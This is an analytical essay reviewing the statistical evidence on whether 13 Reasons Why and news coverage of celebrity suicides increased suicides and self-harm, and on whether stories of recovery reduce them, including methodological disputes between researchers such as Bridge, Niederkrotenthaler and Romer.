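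### How an interrupted time series works

Like Phillips's work on newspapers, the studies of deaths after the release are ecological. They use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend past an event and measures the departure from it, whereas Phillips averaged neighbouring years. Felton (2023) explains the reasoning in full in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*.

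The researcher starts with a long run of monthly counts from before the event and fits a model to them. The model describes the usual level, the trend, the rise and fall within each year and, often, the tendency of one unusual month to follow another (autocorrelation). The researcher then runs the model forward into the months after the event, as though the event had not happened, which gives a forecast with a margin of error. The estimated effect for a month is

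effect = observed count − forecast count

and the researcher calls it statistically significant if the observed count falls outside the margin. Dividing the two counts instead of subtracting gives a rate ratio.

Felton studied visits to American emergency departments for self-harm by girls aged ten to nineteen. A model built on data from January 2006 to March 2017 forecast about 9,160 visits for April 2017. The actual number was an estimated 10,460, so the effect was 1,297 visits, or 14%.

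This is the effect of the series only if the model captured the earlier pattern correctly and nothing else changed when the series was released. Felton concedes that the first condition almost never holds exactly. The size of the forecast error therefore matters.

The estimated effect depends on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 130 young people in a country die by suicide in the April after a series comes out, and an average month the year before had 100 such deaths. With that average as the baseline, the rate ratio is 130/100 = 1.30, or 30 extra deaths. But if April always has 10% more such deaths than the average month, and deaths in this age group have been growing by 8% a year, the expected number is 100 × 1.10 × 1.08 = 118.8. The ratio is then 130/118.8 = 1.09, or about 11 extra deaths.

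Chance could also explain 11 extra deaths much more easily than 30. Death counts ordinarily vary by about the square root of the expected number, or 10 to 11 deaths here, so 30 extra deaths would be about three times the ordinary variation and would seldom occur by chance.

The same pattern appears in real data. In a 2022 paper that Guinovart and colleagues summarise, Mark Sinyor, a Toronto psychiatrist, and his colleagues studied emergency visits for self-harm in Ontario after the series came out. Patients aged ten to nineteen made 290 more visits than a year earlier, but only 60 more than forecast.

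### Deaths and hospital visits after the release

Using American death records from 2013 to 2017, Bridge and colleagues found that the suicide rate among people aged ten to seventeen was 29% higher than expected in April 2017 (rate ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.53). It was the highest monthly rate in the five years. The rate did not rise significantly among people aged eighteen to sixty-four. Homicides did not rise either. The researchers had included them as a check, because a general disturbance in young people's lives would probably affect both kinds of death.

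They had expected the strongest effect among girls, but the rate rose by 35% among boys and by a statistically insignificant 15% among girls.

The paper also estimates that there were 195 additional deaths among boys and girls aged ten to seventeen between April and December 2017 (interval 168 to 222), although it found a significant rise only in boys. The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The interval matches what one gets by treating 195 as a simple count of events, since 1.96 × √195 is about 27, but 195 is the difference between some 1,350 observed deaths and a forecast. Chance variation in 1,350 deaths alone gives a margin of about 72 either way, and the forecast has its own error.

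The timing is a bigger problem. Of the 195 excess deaths, 137 fell between May and December, and December was well above the forecast. If a story triggers suicides, the rise should come within days or weeks. An excess that persists in December more likely means the forecast was too low all along.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used the same federal records but went back to 1999 and looked at ages ten to nineteen. Netflix published no viewing figures that would show when people were paying attention to the series, so they collected 1.4 million Twitter posts and 26,000 Instagram posts about it from April to June 2017. Of the Twitter users who posted about it in those months, 84% first did so in April, and interest had almost gone by the end of June. They therefore counted deaths from April to June.

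There were 94 more suicides than forecast over the three months (interval 39 to 150), a rise of 13%. The rise was 12% among males (3 to 22%) and 22% among females (7 to 36%), but these intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. There was no change among people in their twenties and older. Too few had died by the method shown in the series for a separate analysis, and most of the extra deaths were by a different method. There is therefore no sign of method transmission in the death records, and if the series did contribute to the rise, it did so by triggering.

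Sinyor and colleagues asked the same question in Ontario in 2019. Guinovart and colleagues report that 264 people under thirty died by suicide there in the nine months after the release, 40 (18%) more than forecast. The suicide method shown in the series did not become more common. This is the only study of deaths in the review that uses records from outside the United States. The two American teams analysed the same deaths, so their agreement about the spring of 2017 is weaker evidence than it seems. However, the Ontario rise was about as large among people in their twenties as among teenagers, and neither American team found any change in the older group. A drama about school should, if anything, affect people in their twenties less than teenagers.

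Hospital records cover many more people, nearly all of whom survived. Cooper and colleagues (2018) studied a children's hospital in Oklahoma that admitted 775 patients for suicidal thoughts or self-harm between January 2012 and October 2017. Admissions after the show's release were higher than their model forecast, but the hospital admitted only about eleven such patients a month. Admissions had also been rising before the release, apparently by about 2.4% a month, which would compound to a third in a year. When growth is that steep, a small error in estimating the trend can be mistaken for an effect of the show.

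Felton's study is stronger because it uses a national sample of emergency departments. The 14% rise among girls (interval 6.5 to 23%) lasted through April and May and ended by June. Boys showed no rise, nor did adults aged 40 to 65, who were unlikely to watch the series or identify with Hannah. The method shown in the series also made up an unusually large share of girls' visits in April and May, which suggests that some girls who survived had copied it.

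Felton also tested how often the procedure raises a false alarm by forecasting sixty earlier months in which nothing comparable had happened. About three of the sixty should have fallen outside their 95% intervals, but six did, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Still, April 2017 departed further from its forecast than any of those months did. Doctors who had heard of the series also do not seem to have simply become quicker to call an injury deliberate, because recorded accidental injuries did not fall.

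Le and colleagues (2022) used data on ten- to seventeen-year-olds from the same national sample of emergency departments and found a rise among boys as well. The studies differ most in their findings for boys and girls.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | US suicides, ages 10–17, April 2017 | 35% more | 15% more, not significant |
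| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2019 | US suicides, ages 10–19, April–June 2017 | 12% more | 22% more |
| Sinyor and colleagues, 2019 | Ontario suicides, under 30, April–December 2017 | 24% more | 23% more |
| Le and colleagues | US emergency visits, ages 10–17, first two months | A rise | A rise |
| Felton | US emergency visits, ages 10–19, April 2017 | No clear change | 14% more |

### Romer's objections

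Dan Romer, the research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted the results of Bridge and colleagues and reanalysed their data. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, first objects that the rise began before the series came out. He removed the long-term trend and the autocorrelation from the monthly rates and found, as Bridge and colleagues had, that suicides among boys were unusually high in April 2017. The excess was 0.173 per 100,000, over a third of the usual monthly rate. But the excess was just as large in March, and the series was available only on the last day of that month. A cause already present in March could have continued into April, making the timing of the release a coincidence. According to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), Netflix had made a similar argument,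 pointing to increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017, both before the release.

Romer's next objection is that the people affected were not those imitation would predict. In earlier cases, such as *Tod eines Schülers*, the rise was clearest among those who resembled the character in age and sex, but here the character is a girl and the excess was among boys. Romer did find a small rise among girls, confined to April, which was not statistically significant. He thought this more convincing as a sign of imitation than the larger rise among boys. He also thought that the first season had probably done vulnerable young female viewers more harm than good, but he disputed whether national death totals can show that harm.

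Finally, he argued that Bridge and colleagues had underestimated the trend. Suicide rates among Americans aged ten to twenty-four rose 57% between 2007 and 2018, according to *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, a study of the series' content. Among males aged fifteen to nineteen, Romer reports, the rate rose 20% from 2016 to 2017. The forecast in the Bridge paper was nearly flat for 2017, so ordinary growth appeared as excess, as it did with the flat baseline in the invented example. This would explain why the excess lasted until December.

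The objection about the trend seems right to me as applied to the 195 deaths, but Romer's own method has the opposite weakness.

He fitted his trend to all sixty months, including the nine after the release. If the series had raised suicides for the rest of the year, his trend would have risen too and hidden the effect. The 20% rise for 2017 also includes any deaths that the series triggered.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, answered that March was not an ordinary month because Netflix had been showing trailers aimed at young people since 1 March. They argued that boys might identify with Hannah's distress too, and that the boy's suicide attempt gave male viewers a character of their own sex. They wrote that their models had allowed for both trend and season, whereas Romer's ignored the season. Romer had also reproduced their main result, the April rise among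 boys, and a second team had independently found a rise.

The original paper's results were similar when March was left out and when it was counted as part of the period after the release. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later gave the month of trailers a separate term when they analyzed their American data and the Ontario data, and still found a pooled rate ratio of 1.18. These checks show that the choice of baseline month does not produce the rise, but they cannot show that the series caused it, because whatever raised the March figure might also have raised April's.

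In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer (2020) replied that hardly anyone had been paying attention in March. Google searches about suicide did not increase noticeably until 6 April. Conversations on an American crisis text line followed their usual trend in March and fell sharply after the release. He also cited Twitter data, but they don't cover March, because the researchers collected posts only from 1 April. The search data are better evidence. It would be surprising if short trailers had affected boys as strongly as the thirteen episodes did, and Bridge and colleagues gave no evidence that they had.

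The fall in crisis conversations is harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues found 12.7% fewer conversations on the text line in the first 18 days and 29.5% fewer over 49 days. Fewer young people may have been in distress, or viewers may have been less willing to get in touch because the series made asking for help look pointless, as critics had complained. Netflix promoted sources of help before the second season, and conversations increased after it.

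Romer also claimed that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had found no effect for April alone, but their published figures show an effect of 14% among males and 27% among females. When the researchers transformed the data to reduce the influence of extreme months, the April results for each sex narrowly missed significance (p = 0.11 and 0.10), but the three-month results remained significant.

Felton suggests that one effect might appear in girls' hospital visits and boys' deaths, because girls attempt suicide more often and boys die by suicide more often. This explains why girls' deaths might barely change, but not why boys' deaths would rise while their hospital visits stayed the same, since attempts outnumber deaths among boys too. The rise in boys' deaths is therefore the weakest part of the case against the series, unless Le and colleagues are right that boys' visits also increased.

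### Weeks and seasons

Romer had suggested that weekly figures might separate March from April, and he obtained them for 2013 to 2018. His analysis appeared online on 19 December 2022. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, adolescent suicides follow the school year, rising in spring and falling in the summer holidays. People aged twenty-five to twenty-nine have no summer dip. After adjusting for season, long-term trend and autocorrelation, Romer found no sign that the series had affected suicides among adolescent boys in 2017, and he called the spring rise "coincidental".

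Suicides do rise in spring, and a study that ignored this would go wrong, but the studies Romer criticised accounted for it. Bridge and colleagues had only four earlier springs from which to estimate the seasonal pattern, while Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had eighteen. Romer's own six years of data include 2017, so his estimate of a normal spring partly reflects whatever happened that spring.

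Weekly figures also make small effects hard to see. Based on the 2019 paper, about 55 Americans aged ten to nineteen would have been expected to die by suicide each week that spring. A 13% rise adds about seven, no more than the ordinary week-to-week variation. Combining several weeks helps, but brings the analysis closer to monthly totals. Romer's result weakens the claim that the series increased deaths among boys, but does not disprove it.

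Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the Editor*, responded that Romer had given no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings. They pointed out that several studies had found harm, in deaths, suicide attempts, hospital visits and suicidal thoughts. The journal printed Romer's answer, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (2023), some months before the letter itself. He objected that several studies finding harm do not settle the question, and repeated that March had been almost as bad as April. Neither side had new data on who had watched the series.

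Later summaries have not resolved the disagreement. *Mental Health and Suicide Attempts in Adolescents*, a systematic review from 2025, reports the seasonal finding and the lack of a direct effect on male suicides. Guinovart and colleagues gave more weight to the studies that found increases, but said that nobody could establish a causal relationship.

The rise in self-harm among girls is the most convincing of these findings. It appeared in the expected group and month and faded along with public interest. The method shown in the series also became more common among the patients. An increase in deaths in the spring of 2017 is plausible, especially among girls, but its size depends heavily on the forecast. There is little reason to believe that the series was still causing deaths in December.

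### Viewers who finished and viewers who stopped

Population totals cannot show whether the same series harmed some viewers and helped others, so Romer, Florian Arendt and their colleagues ran a panel study, questioning the same people more than once. They surveyed 729 Americans aged eighteen to twenty-nine who had access to Netflix, ten days before the second season came out and again a month after. By the second survey, some had watched the whole season, some had stopped partway, and some had not watched at all.

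Viewers who stopped partway were more likely to show an increased risk of suicide at the second survey, especially if they were students. Those who finished showed a lower risk than the others and were more willing to help someone in a crisis. According to Guinovart and colleagues, self-harm and suicidal thoughts fell among students who watched to the end but rose among non-students who did the same.

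Viewers in the study decided for themselves whether to finish the series, and their reasons may also have affected their risk, a problem called self-selection. Suppose two students give the same answers in the first survey. One goes through a bad break-up during the next week, loses the energy for a grim drama after three episodes, and feels worse a month later. The other has an easy month and watches to the end. Stopping will then be associated with higher risk than finishing, even if the series had no effect on either student.

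Some viewers may also have stopped watching because the series upset them. In that case, watching harmed them, but stopping did not and might have spared them worse harm. The panel is better than a single survey because the first survey lets researchers allow for how people felt beforehand, but it cannot account for what happened to them between surveys.

Romer and his colleagues thought the show harmed vulnerable viewers who stopped partway and helped viewers who finished. If they are right, the Annenberg Public Policy Center points out, the people most at risk may never have reached the last episode of the first season. In that case, the scene that Netflix cut could not have affected them directly. But the panel members were all adults, and they watched the second season, which carried more warnings and followed a year of public argument. The youngest viewers of the first season might have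 reacted differently.

Self-selection also affects who watches. Guinovart and colleagues report that viewers of the series were more likely to be female and to have harmed themselves in the past. In one study of 242 adolescents in a psychiatric hospital, viewers were about two and a half times as likely as non-viewers to have harmed themselves in the past year without intending to die. The survey did not establish whether the series contributed to the self-harm or whether young people who were already hurting themselves were drawn to a story about someone in pain.

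Hong and colleagues questioned 87 young people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About half had watched the series, and about half of those believed that it had increased their risk of suicide. Viewers who identified with Hannah reported more suicidal thoughts. But these answers do not establish that the series raised their risk. People who are already very unhappy may identify with an unhappy character for that reason, and they may look back on a story differently after a crisis.

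Netflix commissioned Northwestern University to survey more than 5,000 adolescents, young adults and parents in several countries. Most of the teenagers who had watched the series said it had helped them understand depression better, and many said it had helped them talk to their parents. The survey did not measure suicidal behaviour, however, and the series could have helped some viewers understand depression while making other viewers' crises worse.

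Random assignment would remove self-selection, and *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of “13 Reasons Why”* used it in part. The study was a partially randomised preference trial, in which people with a firm preference follow it and the researchers assign the rest by lot. It followed 157 adolescents for about a month, and viewers became more likely to discuss suicide with others. But the sample was far too small to detect a change in suicide attempts. Guinovart and colleagues say that the later seasons moved away from suicide, so the trial provides little evidence about the season that caused the alarm.

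### What viewing records could settle

Researchers could answer much of this if they could link Netflix's records of which accounts played which episodes, and when, to hospital and death records while protecting people's privacy. Hawton's group made a simple version of that comparison for *Casualty* by asking patients whether they had seen the episode.

The 2019 figures show how informative the records could be. They imply that about 710 Americans aged ten to nineteen would have been expected to die by suicide from April to June 2017, and that about 94 more did. Suppose that 30% of the age group watched the series (an invented figure) and that viewers had previously been at the same risk as everyone else. The expected deaths would then be 213 among viewers and 497 among non-viewers. If the series triggered all the extra deaths, and only among viewers, 307 viewers would have died, and the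 rate ratio would be 1.44 for viewers and 1.00 for non-viewers. If an unrelated trend raised the risk of all young people, the ratio would be about 1.13 in both groups. These results are easy to tell apart, whereas the national total is the same in both cases.

The dates would help with the dispute over the March rise. If the trailers caused it, it should be concentrated among people who had watched one. If the rate also rose among people who had seen neither a trailer nor an episode, something else must have been raising it.

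Viewers were probably not at the same risk as everyone else, so comparing them with non-viewers would mislead. Researchers could instead compare the weeks after each person began watching with the weeks before. That removes lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression, but not the effect of a bad week that led someone to start the series. Researchers could also compare people who reached the last episode shortly before the scene was cut in July 2019 with people who reached it shortly after. These groups should be much alike, so a difference in their later hospital visits would be evidence about the effect of the scene itself. By then, though, the first season's audience may have been too small to reveal a difference.

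Families share accounts, so the records might not show whether a teenager or a parent was watching. Felton also points out that a release can affect people who never see the series. If a viewer harms herself, a friend who has not watched may be influenced by her, and both may see posts about it online. Such friends would appear in the records as non-viewers, making the effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would therefore also need to interview patients about what they had seen, whom they had talked to, and what had been happening in their lives before they watched.

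## Which stories are followed by more suicides, and which by fewer

Until somebody links viewing records to hospital and death records, researchers can learn more from the existing studies only by pooling them in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Reviewers have pooled studies of fictional suicides, news reports about real suicides, and stories about people who came through a crisis.

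### Two reviews of fiction

For their 2021 meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues searched five databases and included twelve studies of fiction, six of deaths and six of attempts. They rated each study on how easily something other than the broadcast could have produced its result. Most of the older studies did badly, largely because the researchers had not allowed for long-term trends. Only two studies of deaths did well enough to be rated "moderate risk of bias", and the main estimate, a rate ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.27), comes from those two.

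Both studies examined the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Ontario. The figure is therefore an estimate for a single series and may not reflect the usual effect of a fictional suicide.

Niederkrotenthaler led the American study, and Sinyor, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, led the Ontario one. Niederkrotenthaler was also one of the two people who rated the studies for bias, so he rated his own work. The ratings are easy to defend, since both studies adjusted for trend, season and autocorrelation. But the reviewers also improved the two studies by adding a separate term for March 2017, the month of the trailers, which they could do only for their own studies because they had the data. The original papers had reported rises of 13% and 18%, and one would expect the average to fall between them, closer to the result of the much larger American study. It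 came out at the top of the range, probably because of the new term. Setting aside a month with many deaths lowers the forecast for April and so raises the estimated effect. Doing so is right only if the trailers caused the deaths in March, which was the point in dispute with Romer.

The two better studies of attempts, one on the 1996 episode of *Casualty* and one from the Oklahoma children's hospital, both found a rise. Their pooled rate ratio is 1.33, but its interval of 0.84 to 2.09 includes both no effect and a doubling. The interval is wide because the reviewers used a random-effects model, which assumes that different stories may have different effects, and they had only two results, which differed greatly in size. Adding the four weaker studies gives 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47), but the extra precision comes from studies that the reviewers distrusted.

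The reviewers also found signs of publication bias. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, so those with low estimates may be missing from the record. A plot of the estimates against their precision then looks lopsided. The reviewers thought it did for deaths, and possibly for attempts, where all six estimates were above 1. Six points are too few to show a shape clearly, and a real effect would also produce estimates above 1. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because research in this field has often begun after a doctor or journalist was alarmed by a week with unusually many cases.

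Three years earlier, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson had reached the opposite conclusion. His *13 Reasons Why Not* (2018) reviewed population studies, smaller surveys and experiments, and concluded that current data did not support the theory that fictional suicides are contagious. In *Psychology Professor* (2018), a news item from Stetson, his university, he went further and said that there was no evidence of a link. The paper supports only the weaker claim, since the repeat broadcast of *Tod eines Schülers* is evidence of a link, even if one considers it poor.

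Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Ferguson combined randomised experiments with studies of whole populations, and counts of deaths with questionnaires about depression. He also left out several key studies and did not grade the rest for quality. Mixing outcomes matters because there may be an effect on one but not another. Suppose a film makes no difference to the mood of a hundred healthy students in a laboratory but prompts one attempt among a hundred thousand viewers. An average over both kinds of study will be close to zero and a poor guide to whether the film is dangerous.

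The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ferguson's paper appeared in October 2018, before either of the studies behind the figure of 1.18. Of the four older studies of deaths in the 2021 review, only the one on *Tod eines Schülers* found an association, and it counted suicides by only one method. On the evidence available in 2018, a reader could reasonably have agreed with Ferguson that nobody had shown a general effect of fiction. The case for a different conclusion now depends almost entirely on the evidence about *13 Reasons Why*. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, in *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*, call the evidence on media contagion mixed, which is fair for fiction.

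Ferguson had not changed his mind by 2020. In *Results don't back Netflix's 13 Reasons Why link to suicide*, he pointed out that several popular male performers had died by suicide in the same period, and that Bridge and colleagues had not controlled for this when they found a rise among boys. Those deaths could help to explain the excess later in 2017, but they could explain the April peak only if one of them had happened by then. He also surveyed 174 young people and their caregivers, and found no link between watching fiction about suicide and having suicidal thoughts. Those who watched it had fewer symptoms of depression. Young people who feel well may be more willing to watch a grim drama, so the survey suffers from self-selection as much as those that pointed to harm. Depression and suicidal thoughts were associated with bullying, family troubles and other people's suicides in real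 life.

### Real deaths in the news

Ferguson thinks that people are more likely to imitate real people than fictional ones, and research on news coverage partly supports this. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of news coverage, with data from 1947 to 2016, and based its main estimates on the 20 better ones. Suicides rose by 13% (confidence interval 8 to 18%) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, over a typical follow-up of four weeks. The table compares these results with those for fiction.

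| What the studies examined | Studies | Pooled rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction: deaths, better studies (*13 Reasons Why* only) | 2 | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.27 |
| Fiction: deaths, all studies | 6 | 1.18 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Fiction: attempts, better studies | 2 | 1.33 | 0.84 to 2.09 |
| Fiction: attempts, all studies | 6 | 1.25 | 1.07 to 1.47 |
| News: all deaths after a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
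| News: deaths by the method the celebrity used | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| News: all deaths, for each additional article about suicide | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

The 18% rise in suicides found after fiction and the 13% rise found after news reports are not directly comparable, because they have different denominators. The fiction studies counted deaths among the young people the series was made for. The news reviewers counted deaths in the whole population, to prevent anyone from picking out the one age group with a striking result. About 47,000 Americans died by suicide in 2017, or nearly 12,000 in an average three months. The 94 additional deaths that the American study found among ten- to nineteen-year-olds would raise the three-month total by less than 1%.

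The figure for celebrities has weaknesses too. The studies varied widely, and the plot of their results was lopsided enough to suggest that some studies that found no effect were never published. Three of the fourteen studies concerned the same American film actor, and when the reviewers dropped two of those three, the ratio fell to 1.10. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports no apparent increase in suicides there after that actor's death, despite wide media coverage, though three studies elsewhere had found one.

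The last row of the table gives the change per article, so it doesn't prove that ordinary reporting is harmless. If the effect multiplies with each article, twenty more would mean a rise of about 4%, with an interval from a 6% fall to a 17% rise, so the rise could be as large as the one after celebrity deaths. Most of these studies followed deaths for only a day or so, and they combined obituaries, statistics, advice columns and reports of inquests. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cautioned that some kinds of report may still do harm.

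Some of the 30% increase in deaths by the celebrity's own method is surely due to method transmission, but that cannot be the whole effect. If a quarter of all suicides involve the method, a 30% rise in those deaths adds 7.5% to the total, even if nobody switched from another method, but the total rose by 13%. The two estimates come from partly different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that news of a famous death also triggers some suicides by other methods. The reviewers drew the same conclusion, and thought that identification with the dead person and a growing sense that suicide is an acceptable response to trouble (a change of norms) might both be at work, along with information about the method.

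In *Suicide in the media* (2005), the sociologist Steven Stack used regression on 419 findings from 55 studies of real suicides to see which kinds of study were more likely to find imitation. Studies of entertainers or politicians were 5.27 times more likely to find it than other studies, and studies of women's suicides were 4.89 times more likely. Studies of television stories were 79% less likely, which Stack attributed to television's shorter coverage. He also noted that earlier reviewers had found imitation more often in research on real suicides than in research on fiction.

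His method has a serious flaw. It counts each finding only as a yes or a no, so a small study that misses a real effect counts against that effect as much as a large study that rules it out. Only about a third of the findings were positive, but this does not refute the effect, because many of the studies were too small to detect a modest rise. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues add that he set no clear rules for which studies to include and did not allow for researchers who analysed the same deaths twice. His multipliers are best used as a guide to what to investigate.

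There are several reasons for news to have a stronger effect than fiction. People can learn something about the world from a real death. When a person with talent, money and admirers dies by suicide, an unhappy reader may conclude that nothing would help him either, whereas a character dies because a writer decided it. News outlets also all repeat the story over several days, which Phillips gave as the explanation for the gap between news and television films. Finally, the public has often known a celebrity for years.

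*Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide* found that suicides in South Korea rose more after the death of an actor who was still playing leading parts than after the deaths of two whose popularity had passed. It suggests this was because viewers had had many chances to feel for the characters he played. If so, his roles had built up the sympathy that made the news of his death dangerous. The pooled news studies are consistent with this, since suicides rose 17% after the deaths of entertainers and 8% after those of other celebrities. But most of the research on entertainers looked at one very famous person at a time, so the studies cannot separate the effect of profession from that of fame. The South Korean study also includes a businessman, the heir to a large company, whose death was followed by as large a rise as the others, and newspapers had printed more articles about him.

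Another possibility is that fiction is more varied. Reports of celebrity suicides mostly describe the death of an admired person. Television dramas include deaths, rescues, ambiguous endings and crisis-line volunteers, and researchers have often analyzed them together. If some of these help viewers and others harm them, the average effect will be close to zero.

### Stories of people who come through

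In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, the bird-catcher Papageno believes he has lost the woman he loves and intends to kill himself, until three boys remind him that he has other options. Researchers in Vienna named the opposite of the Werther effect after him. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after a story about someone who comes through a crisis.

The first evidence came from *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, a 2010 study of Austrian media reports. Suicides fell slightly after reports about people who had suicidal thoughts and got through them without acting on them, and rose after reports that repeated false beliefs about suicide. The study was ecological, like nearly all research on the Werther effect. The researchers had also sorted the reports into many types, so a few associations were likely to appear by chance. Researchers in Toronto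 later found a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Researchers can test the Papageno effect experimentally because it is ethical to give vulnerable people a story that might help them, but not to expose them to a story to see whether it leads them to suicide. Most of the later work therefore consists of randomised trials, which avoid self-selection.

Benedikt Till and colleagues came close to testing both effects at once in a 2015 laboratory experiment, *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*. They randomly assigned ninety-five adults to watch a film whose main character dies by suicide, a film whose main character overcomes a suicidal crisis, or a drama without any such theme. After the film that ended in suicide, suicidal thoughts increased among viewers who had started with more of them than most. This is one of the few studies of fiction to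 assign viewers at random, but it is very small, with about thirty people per film. Viewers also answered the questionnaire straight after the film, so any change may have been brief.

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled the original data for all 2,350 participants in eight trials of hopeful stories. It concentrated on people with some vulnerability to suicide and on first-person accounts of getting through a crisis. The control groups saw something similar in length and style on another subject. In six trials with 569 vulnerable participants, those who had seen a story of recovery had somewhat fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.39). That difference would move a person from the exact middle of the group to a position where about 41% had fewer suicidal thoughts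 and 59% had more.

That is a small benefit, and the researchers measured it over four weeks at most. Four of the eight trials found no significant change on their own. Attitudes to seeking help did not clearly improve (0.14, interval −0.15 to 0.43). The reviewers had run several of the trials themselves, but two outsiders rated the studies for bias, so this review is better protected against its authors' hopes than the one on fiction. The trials also tested whether these accounts harm people in distress, who on average did not get worse after reading them.

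None of the trials could show a fall in deaths, which would require an enormous number of participants, so the evidence has to come from population totals. A June 2026 paper by Sangsoo Shin, Stack and colleagues, which the psychiatrist David Gratzer presents in his newsletter, mentions two findings about invented stories. The United States had 245 fewer suicides than expected while a hip-hop song about a person who survives a crisis by calling a helpline was in the public eye. Fewer suicides also followed major American films with a story of recovery. These findings are open to the same doubts as those about *13 Reasons Why*, since they depend on a forecast and nobody knows who had heard the song. There is no good reason to accept the 94 additional deaths of spring 2017 but dismiss the 245 fewer, or the reverse.

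### When the dead person is a villain

The rise in suicides after a famous person's suicide does not appear when the public regards that person as a villain. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite two studies for this, Stack's study of American celebrities between 1948 and 1983 and an Austrian study from 2009. Stack's 2005 review found that studies of stories that stressed negative views of suicide were 99% less likely to find imitation than other studies.

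The finding that reports of a hated man's suicide do less harm than reports of a well-liked man's counts in favour of identification, or at least of some kind of sympathy. If a report worked only by reminding people that suicide exists or by informing them of a method, the two would do equal harm. People seem to copy those they like or recognise themselves in.

The evidence that villains' suicides lead to little imitation is weaker than researchers make it sound. Few famous villains die by suicide in any one country, and even if there were a small effect, chance would often hide it in a handful of deaths. These deaths also differ from those of admired people in other ways. A criminal who dies facing arrest or disgrace has troubles that few readers share, and newspapers probably print fewer affectionate tributes. Some researchers now take the finding for granted when they design a study. *Do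 media coverage of suicides and search frequency on suicides*, a study of South Korean online posts, left out an entertainer who had died while under suspicion of sexual assault, partly because earlier work suggested that such deaths lead to little imitation. That choice was sensible for the study's purpose, but excluded cases cannot be used to test the claim. All these deaths were real, so the studies don't show how audiences respond to the suicide of a fictional villain.

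### The features that seem to matter

In *Is the narrative the message?* (2023), Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues use "narrative" to mean the way a journalist puts the meaning of a death in context, and they think it can have significant consequences for readers. Critics of *13 Reasons Why* worried about four features of its narrative. Viewers came to know Hannah well, saw exactly how she died, saw her death achieve something, and saw her ask for help without success. The evidence is better for some of these features than for others.

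The case for identification is the strongest. Suicides rise more after stories about entertainers, recently visible actors and characters who resemble the viewer, and do not rise after stories about villains. Gauld, Wathelet and colleagues (2019), in *Construction and Validation of an Analytical Grid about Video Representations of Suicide*, think that a viewer who identifies with a character is temporarily less aware of himself. On their account, he ordinarily feels what the character feels while keeping in mind that the feelings are someone else's, and imitation becomes a danger when the shared feeling is stronger than that awareness. They also cite Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that the more strongly people identify with a character, the more likely they are to adopt the character's behaviour. The same process would explain the Papageno effect if the character copes.

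Gauld and colleagues turned this into a checklist of 41 yes-or-no questions for rating a scene. Twenty-seven are about how the director filmed it (close-ups, for example, give a sense of intimacy) and fourteen are about its content. In a test with only nine students, who watched seven short scenes each, scenes with higher scores made viewers identify more with the character. Nobody has tested whether the score predicts suicidal thoughts or acts. The rise in suicides among boys after *13 Reasons Why* is still hard to reconcile with the theory.

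Explicit depiction of the method is the next best supported factor. After a celebrity's suicide, suicides by the same method rise more than suicides overall, and viewers of *Casualty* shifted towards the method shown in the episode. The death records after *13 Reasons Why* do not show such a shift, though Felton found one in girls' emergency visits. Because a shift may move people to a more lethal method, leaving the method out is worthwhile even if it does not prevent any attempts.

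The idea that a story does harm by presenting a death as an achievement is plausible but hard to test. Stack's result about negative views of suicide fits it, as does research on 6,367 Toronto newspaper articles and the deaths in the week after each. Articles that described suicide as inevitable had about twice the odds of preceding a rise in suicides (odds ratio 1.97, interval 1.07 to 3.62), although describing suicide as inevitable is different from presenting it as an achievement. The effect is also hard to measure because raters often disagree about whether a story has this feature. When two trained members of Gauld's team independently judged whether film scenes presented suicide as a solution, their agreement was 0.4, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On most of the other questions it was above 0.6.

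The evidence about stories that show help as useless is the weakest of all. The fall in conversations on the American crisis text line has more than one possible explanation, and the trials of hopeful stories did not show that portraying help as useful makes people more willing to ask for it. The best argument against showing help as useless is that this is false for many people in a crisis, and that a writer loses little by leaving it out.

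### Advice to filmmakers, and whether advice works

The first guidelines were for journalists. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask them not to glorify suicide, describe the method or cover the same death repeatedly, and to tell readers where to find help. The British charity Samaritans warns in its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) that dramatic pictures can glamorise a death and lead vulnerable people to over-identify with the person who died.

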